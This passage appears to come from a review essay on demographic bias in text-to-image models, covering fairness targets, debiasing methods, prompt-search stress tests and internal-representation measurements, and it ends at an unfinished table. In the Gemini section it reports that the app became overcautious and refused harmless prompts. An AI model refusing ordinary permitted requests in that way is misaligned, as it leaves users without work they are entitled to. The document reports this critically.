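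In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) use GPT-4o, a language model, to rewrite each prompt into versions such as "a doctor with dark skin", then divide the pictures among the versions according to a target. They tested this on 30 occupations with a photorealistic variant of Stable Diffusion. When the target was equal shares, the second-lightest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types fell from 69% to 27% of the pictures for high-status occupations, while the two darkest rose from under 2% to 30%. The rewriting took at most half a second per new prompt.

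Whether 30% is the correct share depends on the target, and for some prompts no target makes sense.

### Who chooses the target

Smith and colleagues found that papers on image generators rarely justify their choice of target, whether equal shares or real-world statistics. Current models often meet neither. In one audit they cite, only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures.

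Friedrich and colleagues leave the choice of target proportions to users, but also mention the option of shifting the proportions gradually so that people get used to them. In practice, whoever configures the tool decides, and that may be a company whose users never see the target.

Nizam and Davis try to make the choice visible. The user picks a standard, GPT-4o looks up the figures, and the program records them with their sources and a confidence score. Their example for "doctor" is 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. They acknowledge that GPT-4o may get such figures wrong. For prompts without reliable statistics, the program uses equal shares of the six skin types.

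Nizam and Davis also use equal shares for "a person suspected of a crime". They reject arrest statistics as a target because those statistics reflect policing patterns. This decision is sensible, but it is a moral judgement about which statistics deserve copying, and better data retrieval could not replace it.

Even "equal shares" is ambiguous, because the shares depend on the choice of groups. With FairFace's seven racial classes, Black people would make up 14% of the pictures. Plitsis and colleagues used four groups, one of which merges white, Middle Eastern and Latino people. With those groups, Black people would make up 25% of the pictures, and white, Middle Eastern and Latino people together would make up 25% instead of 43%.

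A better method could have a stated target and a limit, set in advance, on how far results may deviate from it. Smith and colleagues call this threshold fairness and recommend it for anyone who claims to have achieved fairness. But no method of controlling proportions can determine which proportions are right.

### When history or the user has fixed the answer

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) described the resulting outrage over Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to draw white people. Google soon paused the feature, as Morris (2024) reported on 22 February in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. The next day, Google published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, an explanation by Raghavan (2024), one of its senior vice presidents.

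According to Raghavan, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan said the app should follow a prompt exactly when it specifies the person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", or asks for people in a particular cultural or historical context.

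Raghavan does not say whether the tuning changed the model's weights or only its prompts, so the episode may not have involved a post-hoc intervention. But Google's mistake was where it applied the correction, and the same mistake is possible with a post-hoc method. If a Fair Diffusion table had an entry for "soldier" and the program checked nothing else, it would also steer "a German soldier in 1943". With a 50/50 target, it would steer "a female soldier" towards a man half the time.

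*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of error. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Each entry names a historical event, a role in it and the groups that took part. GPT-4o labelled the groups from Wikipedia passages, and two people who checked 130 entries judged about 93% of the labels correct.

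Wan and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for the faces of representative participants, with and without an instruction about diversity, and used FairFace to identify which groups appeared. The table gives their race results for DALL-E 3. Accuracy is the share of the seven racial groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. The last column gives their diversity score, converted into how many more groups appeared, on average, than took part.

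| Prompt | Accuracy | Surplus groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "from diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| Anyone can have the role, irrespective of race | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Even without an instruction, the pictures showed too many groups. Classifier error probably explains part of this. If FairFace classifies race correctly 90% of the time, it will mislabel about one face in a picture of ten people and may count a group that isn't there. That error affects every row, so the drop of about eight points in accuracy is more informative than the absolute figures.

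The paper's most prominent number is less useful. Wan and colleagues report that the instructions increased the divergence from historical diversity by an average of 181.66%, but this combines a 57% increase for race with a 307% increase for gender, which started from a very small value. One of the gender results may also be a copying error, because all four scores for DALL-E 3 match those for Stable Diffusion with the same instruction. The other instruction gave a similar result for gender, so the direction of the effect is not in doubt.

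The rows with facts from Wikipedia show the remedy that Wan and colleagues propose. A language model takes facts about the participants from passages about the event and adds them to the prompt. This made DALL-E 3 more accurate on race than it was with no diversity instruction. Telling the language model only to think step by step worked less well, because its reasoning could state that only men had taken part and still include a plan to add women. Stable Diffusion could not handle the longer prompts.

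A post-hoc method can avoid many historical errors by looking up the facts before it applies a target proportion. Some prompts will still be ambiguous. "The Founding Fathers on stage" could refer to the historical figures or to a modern cast, and only the user knows which one they mean.

### When the house changes with the man

Changing a person's apparent group can also change the rest of the picture. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, give the example of the prompt "face of successful man with his house". Stable Diffusion drew men from a narrow range of racial groups. Two earlier debiasing methods produced more Black and Indian men but also altered the houses, giving some groups poorer or more dilapidated ones. Counting the men by race would show the improvement but miss the change in the houses.

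Their method, Entanglement-Free Attention (EFA), tries to restrict the change to the person. It modifies the cross-attention layers, in which each location in the unfinished picture takes in a weighted mixture of the prompt's word vectors. For a group a, the layer now computes

output = softmax([QKᵀ/√d, AP_a(z)]) × [V, V_a]

QKᵀ/√d contains the usual scores for how relevant each prompt word is to each location, and V is what those words contribute. V_a is what an added phrase such as "a female person" contributes. A small trained network, AP_a, uses the unfinished picture z to score that phrase's relevance at each location. The softmax turns all the scores into weights that add up to one. If the new phrase gets almost no weight at a patch of wall, that patch receives almost the same mixture as before.

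To train the network for "female", Park and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate 2,000 pictures of "a female person", and another program marked where the person was. The training covers two situations:

- The noisy picture shows a woman and the prompt specifies a woman. The loss penalises any use of the added phrase, so the network learns to leave suitable pictures alone.
- The noisy picture shows a woman but the prompt specifies a man. The network has to help the denoiser recover the woman inside the marked area, and the loss penalises using the phrase outside it.

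When someone uses the model, EFA picks a group at random and needs no marked area. It does not change the original weights, so it is post-hoc even though it is trained.

Park and colleagues generated 160 pictures for each of 36 occupations. They compared EFA with Unified Concept Editing, Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning, and two methods that act during generation, Interpret Diffusion and Concept Algebra. Interpret Diffusion adds a fixed vector to the denoiser's activations, and the version of Concept Algebra used here names the target groups. The imbalance score is 0 when the groups have equal shares and 1 when everyone belongs to one group. Background similarity, measured in decibels, compares the area around the person with the same area in the unsteered picture, and higher values are better.

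| Method | Gender imbalance | Background similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 0.48 | 22.6 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.34 | 21.0 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.26 | 17.2 |
| EFA | 0.06 | 32.5 |
| Concept Algebra with named groups | 0.02 | 19.2 |

An imbalance of 0.71 corresponds to a split of about 86/14, and 0.06 to 53/47. Because EFA picks groups at random, even perfect steering would leave an average score of about 0.06 with 160 pictures, so there was almost no room to improve. Ten decibels is a tenfold difference in squared error, so by that measure EFA altered the background about a tenth as much as fine-tuning did. Concept Algebra had the best gender balance but changed the background far more than EFA, so a method can balance gender well without preserving the background.

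EFA largely solves the problem of the houses by assigning the group at random and leaving the house nearly unchanged, so every group should get the same mixture of houses. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* applies a similar idea to pictures of two to four people. The method locates each person and steers them separately, and the paper's example pictures keep the occupational clothing and the background.

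Features of the person are harder to handle. Before a method can preserve the other features, someone has to decide which ones belong to the attribute being changed. For example, if a male doctor becomes a female one, they have to decide whether the haircut, makeup and jewellery should change too. The background score does not measure any of these features. Park and colleagues also report that EFA struggles when Stable Diffusion fails to draw a clear face.

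Many other methods lack even a background test. Nizam and Davis, for example, acknowledge that they did not check whether naming a group in the prompt also changed the setting, clothing or expression.

### Equal numbers of stereotypes

Suppose a method generates 50 male firefighters of all ages and 50 female firefighters who are all about 25, smiling and wearing makeup. The gender split is equal, but the women all look much the same. EFA could produce a result like this because it learns "female" from the women that Stable Diffusion already generates.

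Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, measured this lack of variety in pictures of objects. They asked five image generators for eight everyday products, such as cars, laptops and sofas, either with no customer named or for one of nine groups, as in "car for women". They generated 20 pictures per prompt and had GPT-4o label features such as colour and style. For each feature, they calculated

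concentration = 1 − H / H_max

where H is the entropy of the labels, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and H_max is its largest possible value. The score is 0 if every label is equally common and 1 if all 20 pictures have the same one.

Choi and colleagues found that in 26.6% of the combinations of model, object and group, all 20 pictures shared the same label for a feature, such as rose gold for women's laptops. When they added debiasing instructions to the prompts, the groups' products became more alike, but variety within each group collapsed, so one stereotype replaced another. The experiment shows that reducing the difference between groups can also reduce variety within them, but it involved products, so it does not measure how often this happens in pictures of people.

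For people, *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) reports more encouraging results from refining prompts on three image generators. Stereotypes fell from 14.2% to 4.7% in clothing, from 13.4% to 4.4% in lifestyle, and from 9.4% to 2.9% in props. But "musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, now at a public concert instead of in a studio. The refined prompt for a CEO replaced an authoritative white man with a diverse group around a conference table, so the picture no longer shows a CEO in particular.

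Smith and colleagues warn that a model can reach a 50/50 split and still work badly for one group, and they cite an audit that found white torsos with Black limbs. They list equal quality across groups as a separate standard of fairness, which they call performance parity.

Post-hoc methods can add variety if they measure it, as Debias Anything does by rewarding unusual pictures. But parity constrains only the features someone measures, so each additional feature needs its own measurement and perhaps its own target.

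### Groups without a usable name

Fair Diffusion needs a description of each group, which is a problem when the model has learned little about the words used. Fair Diffusion's fragile results for non-binary people suggest this problem. Friedrich and colleagues reply that every current method for editing diffusion models has the same limitation, and they suggest describing groups with example pictures or in other languages. This might help with groups that have no convenient English name, but someone must still recognise the group and collect the examples.

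A model can also respond poorly when a prompt names the group it draws by default. Nizam and Davis compared their program with three other methods and scored each by summing the squared differences between the actual and target shares of light, medium and dark skin. A score of zero means equal shares.

| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 |
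| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 |
| Nizam and Davis' program | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 |

EntiGen adds fixed phrases to the prompt, and ITI-GEN adds vectors learned from reference pictures. Both made the skin-tone balance worse than it was with no intervention. With EntiGen, 93% of the people in low-status occupations had dark skin. Nizam and Davis explain that captions often mention dark skin but rarely light skin, so "light skin" has little effect in a prompt. This fits Wolfe and Caliskan's finding that CLIP treats white faces as unmarked. But captions can't be the whole explanation, because Nizam and Davis' own program also names groups in the prompt and came much closer to equal shares. The wording and how the pictures are divided among the groups evidently matter as well.

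Fair Diffusion was the best method for moderate-status occupations but made the skin-tone balance worse for low-status ones, where the unsteered model already drew many dark-skinned people. Nizam and Davis say the steering reinforced this tendency. Since Fair Diffusion is designed to choose a direction at random, their explanation implies that steering towards light skin was weaker or less frequent than steering towards dark skin. Stronger steering towards light skin might fix that.

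The scores are only a rough guide. The skin types reported for high-status occupations imply a score of at least 0.23 without intervention under the published formula, rather than the reported 0.179.

Balancing each attribute separately can still leave out some combinations of attributes. A set of 50 white women and 50 Black men is balanced by gender and by race, yet it contains no Black women. A method can avoid this by treating each combination as a group, but the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added. FairFace's two genders, seven races and nine age ranges produce 126 combinations, more than a set of 100 pictures could include.

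Park and colleagues extended EFA to 16 combinations of gender, race and age and still got nearly equal shares, but background similarity fell from 32.5 decibels for gender alone to 24.7 for the combinations. Better engineering may reduce that loss. Someone will still have to choose a finite list of groups, because proportions can only be calculated for defined groups.

### Prompts nobody tested

Most of these evaluations use short prompts about occupations, whereas real users add details. Plitsis and colleagues built an automated search for prompts that never mention gender or race but still produce mostly one group. A language model, Mistral 7B, proposes possible next words. For each candidate, the program starts generating pictures from ten different noise samples, and a simple classifier reads the denoiser's activations to estimate whom the finished pictures will show. The search keeps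 the prompts s with the highest values of

log P(s) + λ × log(average probability of the chosen group)

P(s), the probability that the language model assigns to the prompt, keeps the wording natural, and λ sets the weight the search gives to bias relative to natural wording. Finding one prompt takes about 2.4 minutes on a high-end graphics card.

Small additions to the prompt had large effects on the gender ratio. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew men in 58% of its pictures of an artist, but in 79% when the prompt included "focusing intently". When it included "ethereally beautiful", 84% of the artists were women.

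Plitsis and colleagues also tested two debiased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. One used Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning, and the other used DiffLens, a post-hoc method that edits features inside the denoiser. They removed prompts that revealed the person's gender, then generated ten pictures for each remaining prompt. The table shows the share of men.

| Source of the prompts | Unmodified | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
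|---|---|---|---|
| Standard list of occupations | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model, told to avoid gender | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model, told to hint at men | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Automated search for men | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The fine-tuned model looks almost perfectly balanced on the standard list, but 76% of the people it draws are men on the prompts the search found. Much of this change does not require the search. Prompts from a language model that was simply asked to hint at men produced 73% men, which is within the margin of error. The search made a clearer difference for DiffLens, which otherwise drew too few men.

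For race, the correction weakened even on ordinary prompts. On the standard prompt list, 23% of the people the fine-tuned model generated were Black, close to the 25% target, but the share was only 13% on prompts that the language model wrote without being told to favour any group. Searching for prompts that favour white people produced a smaller white share than these ordinary prompts did.

Plitsis and colleagues did not test Fair Diffusion, but its lookup table would miss many of the prompts their search found, and even a prompt that matched an entry might contain details that counteract the steering. In a preliminary experiment, they trained the fine-tuned model further on prompts from that search. The share of men in its images for the most strongly biased prompts was then 47%, compared with 71% after the same amount of extra training on standard prompts.

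That repair changes the weights, but a post-hoc method could pursue the same goal by monitoring each picture as it forms and steering it only when necessary. Debias Anything already works roughly this way and doesn't depend on a list of prompts. Even so, nobody can test every prompt, and a correct proportion for one prompt is little evidence that the proportion will be correct for another.

### Pictures with nobody in them

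Choi and colleagues also compared the products drawn for each group with those drawn when the prompt named no customer. Their divergence score is 0 when the two sets have identical feature distributions. Products for middle-aged people (0.222) and white people (0.234) were closest to the unspecified ones, while those for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295) were furthest. Products for men scored 0.266. Choi and colleagues infer that the models' defaults overrepresent middle-aged and white people. Another possible explanation is that adding "for white people" to a prompt changes the picture very little because few products are described that way.

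On either reading, a prompt for a car with no people in the picture produces a car more like the one for a white customer than the one for a Black, Asian or Latino customer. Balancing the people in a set of pictures can't correct this, because these pictures have no people in them.

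## Measuring the generic person inside the model

Counting the people or products in generated images describes a model's output. Measuring the generic human inside the model, meaning the numbers that encode "a person" before there is a picture, requires different methods. Few studies have done this, and most of them examine Stable Diffusion because its weights are public.

### Where a person could be represented

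An internal representation is any set of numbers that the model computes on the way from the prompt to the picture. A diffusion model has several, and each supports different conclusions:

- **Prompt embedding.** Comparing the vectors for different prompts shows how the encoder relates words to one another, but not which of those relations the denoiser uses.
- **Cross-attention weights.** These show where in the picture a word acts, but not what it contributes there.
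- **Hidden activations.** These are the outputs of the denoiser's layers, such as the h-space that SelfDebias used. They depend on the prompt, the noise and the step, so "a person" has a whole range of activations that researchers must sample or average.
- **Final latent.** This is the compressed grid after the last denoising step. The decoder adds nothing random to it, so it is already the finished picture in another format.

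None of these numbers has a label such as "male", so researchers compare the numbers for a neutral prompt with those for prompts that name a group, usually by cosine similarity. The result shows only which of the named groups the neutral prompt is closest to, and it can't reveal a group that nobody thought to name.

### Person, woman, man

In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) traced three versions of the same sentence through the model. They took captions that contained "person" or "people" and no other word for a human, then replaced that word with "woman" or "women" and with "man" or "men". Four collections of captions yielded 72,185 of these triplets. For another 811, they took sentences about professions written by ChatGPT and added "female" or "male" before the job title. The three prompts in a triplet started from the same random noise, so any difference between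 the pictures comes from the wording.

They then averaged the cosine similarity over all the triplets, once between the neutral and feminine versions and once between the neutral and masculine ones. The table gives the results for 418 triplets from GCC, a collection of web captions, with five pictures per prompt.

| Stable Diffusion version | Embedding, to "woman" | Embedding, to "man" | Final latent, to "woman" | Final latent, to "man" |
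|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| 2.0 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.767 | 0.790 |
| 2.1 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.755 | 0.782 |

The neutral prompt is closer to the masculine one in every row. Wu and colleagues sum this up as "person = man" and conclude that the bias starts in the text embedding and persists through the rest of the process.

The gaps look tiny partly because the prompts differ by only one word, which keeps all the similarities high. The gaps are easier to judge as distances, calculated by subtracting each similarity from 1. In version 1.4 the distances are 0.091 and 0.069, so the feminine prompt is about a third further from the neutral one. In version 2.1 they are 0.020 and 0.018, a difference of about a tenth, though rounding means it could be anywhere from 5% to 17%.

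Even an exact gap would be hard to interpret, because cosine similarity weights every direction in the embedding equally, while the denoiser's cross-attention layers can amplify a small difference or suppress a large one. Wu and colleagues' figures suggest that the embedding gap is a poor predictor of the gap in the pictures. Between versions 1.4 and 2.1, which use different text encoders, the embedding gap shrank from 0.022 to 0.002, but the latent gap only fell from 0.028 to 0.027.

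For the profession sentences in versions 2.0 and 2.1, the neutral embedding was almost equally similar to the two gendered ones (0.85784 for female and 0.85783 for male). The final latents were still more similar to the male version, by 0.778 to 0.759 in version 2.1. Either the denoiser introduced this difference or it picked up something in the embedding that an average cosine similarity doesn't capture. The measurement can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't establish that the bias starts in the text.

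The word "man" also complicates the comparison, because English has long used it for people in general. An encoder trained on English captions might place "person" near "man" partly for that reason, regardless of the faces in images captioned with either word.

Wu and colleagues use "denoising space" to mean the final latent, not a hidden activation. Their comparison therefore covers the encoder's output and the picture, but not the denoiser's layers in between. Latent similarity also depends on layout and colour. If a person stands further to the left in one picture than in the other, the similarity falls, whatever the person's gender.

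On the GCC captions, all six of the paper's measures of the decoded pictures also leaned towards "man". The paper calls this trend consistent across datasets, but its supplement contains exceptions. On the COCO and Flickr30k captions, which supply 93% of the triplets, CLIP similarity leaned slightly towards "woman" in all three versions of Stable Diffusion. In version 2.1, for example, the Flickr30k scores were 0.823 for "woman" and 0.813 for "man". Measures that depend more on visual structure still favoured "man", so the resemblance in structure is well supported, but whether there is also a resemblance in content depends on the measure.

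To rule out chance, Wu and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for each version of one caption, "person looks at the falling balloons at the conclusion". The latents for the "person" version were again closer to the masculine version than to the feminine one, with similarities of 0.829 and 0.789, even though the embedding similarities differed by only 0.001. That settles the matter for this one caption, but "person = man" is a claim about average resemblance, not about how often men appear. The earlier audits showed that Stable Diffusion can draw more women than men for the word "person".

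### What comes with the person

The neutral pictures also resemble the masculine ones in their surroundings. Wu and colleagues used an object detector to list what appeared in each picture, then compared the lists. In version 1.4, the objects in the neutral GCC pictures had a similarity of 0.414 to those in the masculine pictures and 0.379 to those in the feminine ones. The masculine pictures were the closer match for every dataset and version. On the Flickr30k captions in version 2.0, masculine prompts accounted for 91% of the baseball teams that appeared in gendered pictures, but 31% of the children and 22% of the salads.

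A neutral prompt thus tends to produce a scene like the ones Stable Diffusion generates around men. A method such as Entanglement-Free Attention, which changes the person and preserves the background, would therefore tend to give everyone the setting that the model associates with men.

Wu and colleagues then used cross-attention to investigate how objects came to appear in the images. They treated an object as guided by a word if more than 70% of its area lay where the attention to that word was strong. Objects named in the prompt mostly appeared at similar rates for women and men, while the rates for unnamed objects differed significantly in every dataset. They infer that the model relies on gender cues to fill in what the prompt leaves out. However, the rates for named objects also differed in COCO, by far the largest dataset. Small differences are easier to detect in a large sample, so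 the lack of significant differences in the other datasets may partly reflect a lack of data. Only 15% of the profession pictures, for instance, contained a named object guided by cross-attention.

Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2025), in *BiasMap*, used cross-attention to measure how closely a model ties gender or race to a profession. Their method can compute an attention map for a word that isn't in the prompt, such as "female" when the prompt asks for a doctor. They keep the locations with the strongest attention to each word and calculate

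overlap = area shared by both regions / area covered by either region

If two regions each cover 20% of the picture and share half their area, their overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. Two regions of that size placed at random would overlap by roughly 0.11.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that existing fairness methods may narrow the gap in output proportions but often do not weaken this coupling. This would be direct evidence that correcting the output can leave the internal association unchanged if the measure were sound, but "female" and "doctor" describe the same body, so even a model with no stereotype should attend to both words in the same place. Comparing the overlap for "female" with the overlap for "male" would be more informative, because a stereotype should affect one more than the other.

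### Activations in the denoiser

Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Decoding Diffusion*, measured the hidden activations themselves. ChatGPT wrote descriptions of men and women in various professions. The researchers ran each description through the model, deleted the words that referred to gender, and ran it again from the same noise. To get one stable reading instead of a different one at every step, they added an adapter that makes the model estimate the finished picture in a single pass, and recorded the middle layer during that pass. For each profession they calculated

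gap = distance from neutral to female − distance from neutral to male

A positive gap means the neutral activations are closer to the male ones. They also generated pictures from the neutral descriptions and used CLIP to label the people.

| Profession | Gap in activations | Women in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.0003 | 58% |
| Scientist | 0.0088 | 42% |
| Chef | 0.0138 | 12% |
| Lawyer | 0.0145 | 25% |
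| Farmer | 0.0153 | 23% |
| Doctor | 0.0170 | 45% |
| Police officer | 0.0295 | 10% |
| Engineer | 0.0394 | 2% |
| Construction worker | 0.0428 | 2% |
| Pilot | 0.0470 | 2% |

Across these ten professions, the correlation between the gap and the share of women is −0.86. A straight line fitted to them predicts 47% women where the gap is zero, so for professions, equal distances in the activations correspond to a nearly even split in the pictures. The fit is loose, though, since doctors have a larger gap than chefs but nearly four times the share of women, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

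Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because a pass that estimates the finished picture has already largely determined who is in it. The result shows that the imbalance exists inside the denoiser before there is a picture, but it doesn't separate the prompt embedding's contribution from the denoiser's. The activations also come from a denoiser that the adapter has modified. And a description written for a woman may still contain gender cues, such as a hairstyle, after the gender words are removed.

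In *SCALEX*, a later version of the method, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) avoided those traces by starting from neutral descriptions and adding gender afterwards, in six ways. The gaps across professions produced by adding "female" or "male" correlated at 0.92 with those from "woman" and "man", 0.86 with those from phrases such as "a doctor who is a woman", and 0.84 with those from pronouns. The correlations were 0.85 for first names, which also bring in associations with age and region, and 0.72 for titles such as "Ms." The ranking of professions therefore doesn't depend on one pair of words. Wu and colleagues' comparison lacks this check. The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the researchers repeated them on Stable Diffusion XL.

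*Decoding Diffusion* comes closest to measuring the generic person in a test of hairstyles. Zeng and colleagues compared captions that began "A photo portrait of a person with" to "a photo portrait of a man" and "a photo portrait of a woman". A bald head and a well-groomed beard put the activations closer to the man by 0.201, while shoulder-length hair with soft curls put them closer to the woman by 0.208. When a prompt says "person", the other words can evidently do much to determine gender. The test did not include "a photo portrait of a person" with nothing added, which would have placed the default on the same scale.

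### From a biased embedding to biased pictures

If an embedding leans towards one group, must the pictures do the same? Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, prove that they must under certain conditions. Let b be a neutral prompt such as "nurse", and let a_1 + b and a_2 + b be the same prompt with a group added, such as "woman nurse" and "man nurse". Each prompt has a distribution of pictures, p. The total variation (TV) between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no pictures in common. Kuchlous and colleagues call a model balanced if, for every group i,

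TV(p_b, p_(a_i + b)) ≤ 1 − v_i

where v_i is roughly the minimum share that the group should have. For an even split between two groups, v_i is 0.5 for both. The proof makes two assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** When the prompt embedding changes by some distance, the denoiser's score, a rescaled form of its noise prediction, changes by at most L times that distance.
- **Distinct groups.** Pictures of different groups hardly overlap, so the total variation between them is at least 1 − ε, where ε is less than half of the smallest v_i.

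Now suppose that the neutral embedding e(b) is very close to that of the first group:

‖e(b) − e(a_1 + b)‖ ≤ ε / (L√T)

where T is the length of the denoising process. Then the total variation between the neutral pictures and the first group's pictures is at most ε, and for every other group it is at least 1 − 2ε, which violates balance.

Smoothness limits how far the scores for the two prompts can differ at any moment. A known theorem about diffusion processes uses the sum of these differences to bound the KL divergence between the two sets of pictures by T × L² × distance². Pinsker's inequality then gives a total variation of at most ε. The neutral pictures are therefore almost the same as the first group's, which hardly overlap with any other group's, so the neutral pictures hardly overlap with those either.

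Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge that the closeness condition is extremely strong. Under their assumptions that the two groups' pictures are distinct and the score is smooth, L√T must be at least (1 − ε)/D, where D is the distance between the two groups' embeddings. The neutral embedding must then lie within εD/(1 − ε) of the first group's. With ε = 0.1, that is a ninth of the distance between the groups, so the neutral prompt must be at least eight times closer to one group than to the other. Even in the mildest case for an even split, with ε just under 0.25, it must be about twice as close.

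The embeddings that Wu and colleagues measured are far from that. For vectors of length one, their average similarities put the neutral prompt about 15% further from the feminine version than from the masculine one in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and about 5% further in version 2.1. The theorem doesn't cover gaps of this size. Kuchlous and colleagues describe an unbiased embedding as necessary for a balanced model, but their proof supports only the weaker claim that a balanced model can't have a neutral embedding almost identical to one group's.

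They also found a mild correlation between the gender lean of the CLIP embeddings for 146 professions and the gender of the people in the pictures Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated. But the training data is imbalanced too, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the embedding. They therefore trained a small model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and generic people, with equal numbers of men and women in each category. Its prompt embeddings came from an older set of word vectors with known gender biases. Two reviewers labelled the pictures it generated.

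| Prompt | Similarity to "woman" | Similarity to "man" | Women in the pictures | Pictures labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | 0.441 | 0.255 | 59.6% | 109 |
| "person" | 0.547 | 0.534 | 50.4% | 139 |
| "philosopher" | 0.176 | 0.290 | 44.6% | 130 |

The shares follow the embeddings even though the data was balanced. The samples are small, and the philosophers' share is within the range chance would produce from an even split, while the nurses' share is only just outside it. The 15-point difference between the two is better evidence because it would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

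Real networks generalise between neighbouring vectors, so some of what this one learned about "woman" probably affected how it draws nurses. A perfectly trained network would treat the vector for "nurse" as a label and draw half of its nurses as women, whichever words lie nearby. More training might therefore reduce the embedding's effect, which makes it hard to extrapolate from this model to Stable Diffusion.

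Both the embedding and the data for "person" were balanced, and the pictures were evenly split by gender. Repeating the experiment with a biased embedding for "person" would show whether the embedding alone can create a default gender. Fair Mapping already did the reverse test for occupations. It made the neutral embeddings nearly equidistant from the male and female versions, but the pictures remained heavily skewed toward one gender.

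### One model, several proportions

How an embedding becomes a picture also depends on settings outside the trained model. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) kept the models fixed and changed only how they generated pictures. They prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A portrait photo of a lawyer", varied the number of denoising steps from 6 to 250, and used a vision-language model to classify whether each person was male.

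As the number of steps increased, the male share rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, and the share of women fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. Each setting had hundreds or thousands of pictures, so chance can't explain the change. An automatic score for picture quality levelled off early, while the male share kept rising.

Roos and colleagues studied other settings on small models trained on deliberately skewed data. In one dataset of faces, nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. Across these models, with the same weights, weak classifier-free guidance could produce less bias than the training data contained, and strong guidance could produce more. Adding fresh noise during generation also increased the bias, but only at certain stages. With coloured digits, where the background colour was the biased feature, noise had no effect if it was added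 before the colour began to form or after it had settled.

Given these results, Roos and colleagues ask which settings reveal the distribution that the model has learned. They suggest using a very large number of steps, which makes the numerical errors negligible. This is reasonable for a model that runs without guidance. But Stable Diffusion normally runs with guidance, which by design moves the pictures away from the learned distribution, however many steps are used.

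An output proportion therefore depends on both the model and its settings. The lawyer prompt had the same embedding at 6 steps as at 250, so measuring the embedding could not have predicted the change. How much the proportions for "a person" would change is unknown, because the test on Stable Diffusion covered only one prompt, whose outputs were already almost entirely male.

### Encoders that follow instructions

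In newer generators that use a language model to encode the prompt, the embedding of "a person" also depends on the system prompt, so it is not fixed. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park and colleagues studied the effect of these system prompts.

They tested eight models, four of which use language models to encode prompts. The 1,024 prompts describe 256 occupations at four levels of detail, from "a botanist" to a long description written by a language model. They generated ten pictures per prompt and used another model to classify the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people. The models with language-model encoders were more biased on average at every level of detail. These models also differ from the other four in training data, size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

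Removing the system prompt is a better test, because it changes only one thing. Park and colleagues averaged the embeddings of six male words, such as "man" and "his", and of six female ones. They then measured the bias of each occupation o as

B(o) = cos(male average, o) − cos(female average, o)

These gender associations were weaker without the system prompt. The reported average similarities for the male and female terms were 0.712 and 0.682 with the system prompt, and 0.705 and 0.692 without it, so the gap fell from 0.030 to 0.013.

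The gender bias in the pictures hardly changed. On a scale where 1 is the most biased, Qwen-Image's score fell from 0.925 to 0.917, while SANA 1.5's rose from 0.906 to 0.916. As with Fair Mapping, greatly reducing the imbalance in the embedding left most of the imbalance in the pictures.

Park and colleagues also had the language models turn their internal representations of neutral prompts back into text. The text often contained gendered words, though fewer when there was no system prompt. The researchers treat this text as a diagnostic tool, since the image generator doesn't necessarily receive it. Its demographic attributes agreed with those in the pictures 64% of the time, which they interpret as a sign that bias passes from the language stage to the picture. That figure needs a baseline, because unrelated text and pictures that were each male 76% of the time would also agree on gender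 about 64% of the time.

Their pictures for "a female civil engineer" often showed white women with blonde hair, though the prompt mentions neither race nor hair. Across the benchmark, naming one attribute made the people more uniform in the others. The model's female engineer therefore differs from its usual engineer in more than gender. Language models can also add unrequested details in words. One expanded "a home health aide" into a description of "a professional woman in her late 40s".

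FairPro, Park and colleagues' post-hoc intervention, rewrites the system prompt for each request. It prompts the generator's own language model to identify stereotypes the user's prompt might trigger, then to write a new instruction that avoids them. The instruction must preserve whatever the user specified, so for "a male art teacher", gender stays fixed while age and ethnicity can vary. The extra call adds about 5% to generation time for Qwen-Image and 23% for SANA 1.5.

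| Method, on plain occupation prompts | Bias, Qwen-Image | Bias, SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
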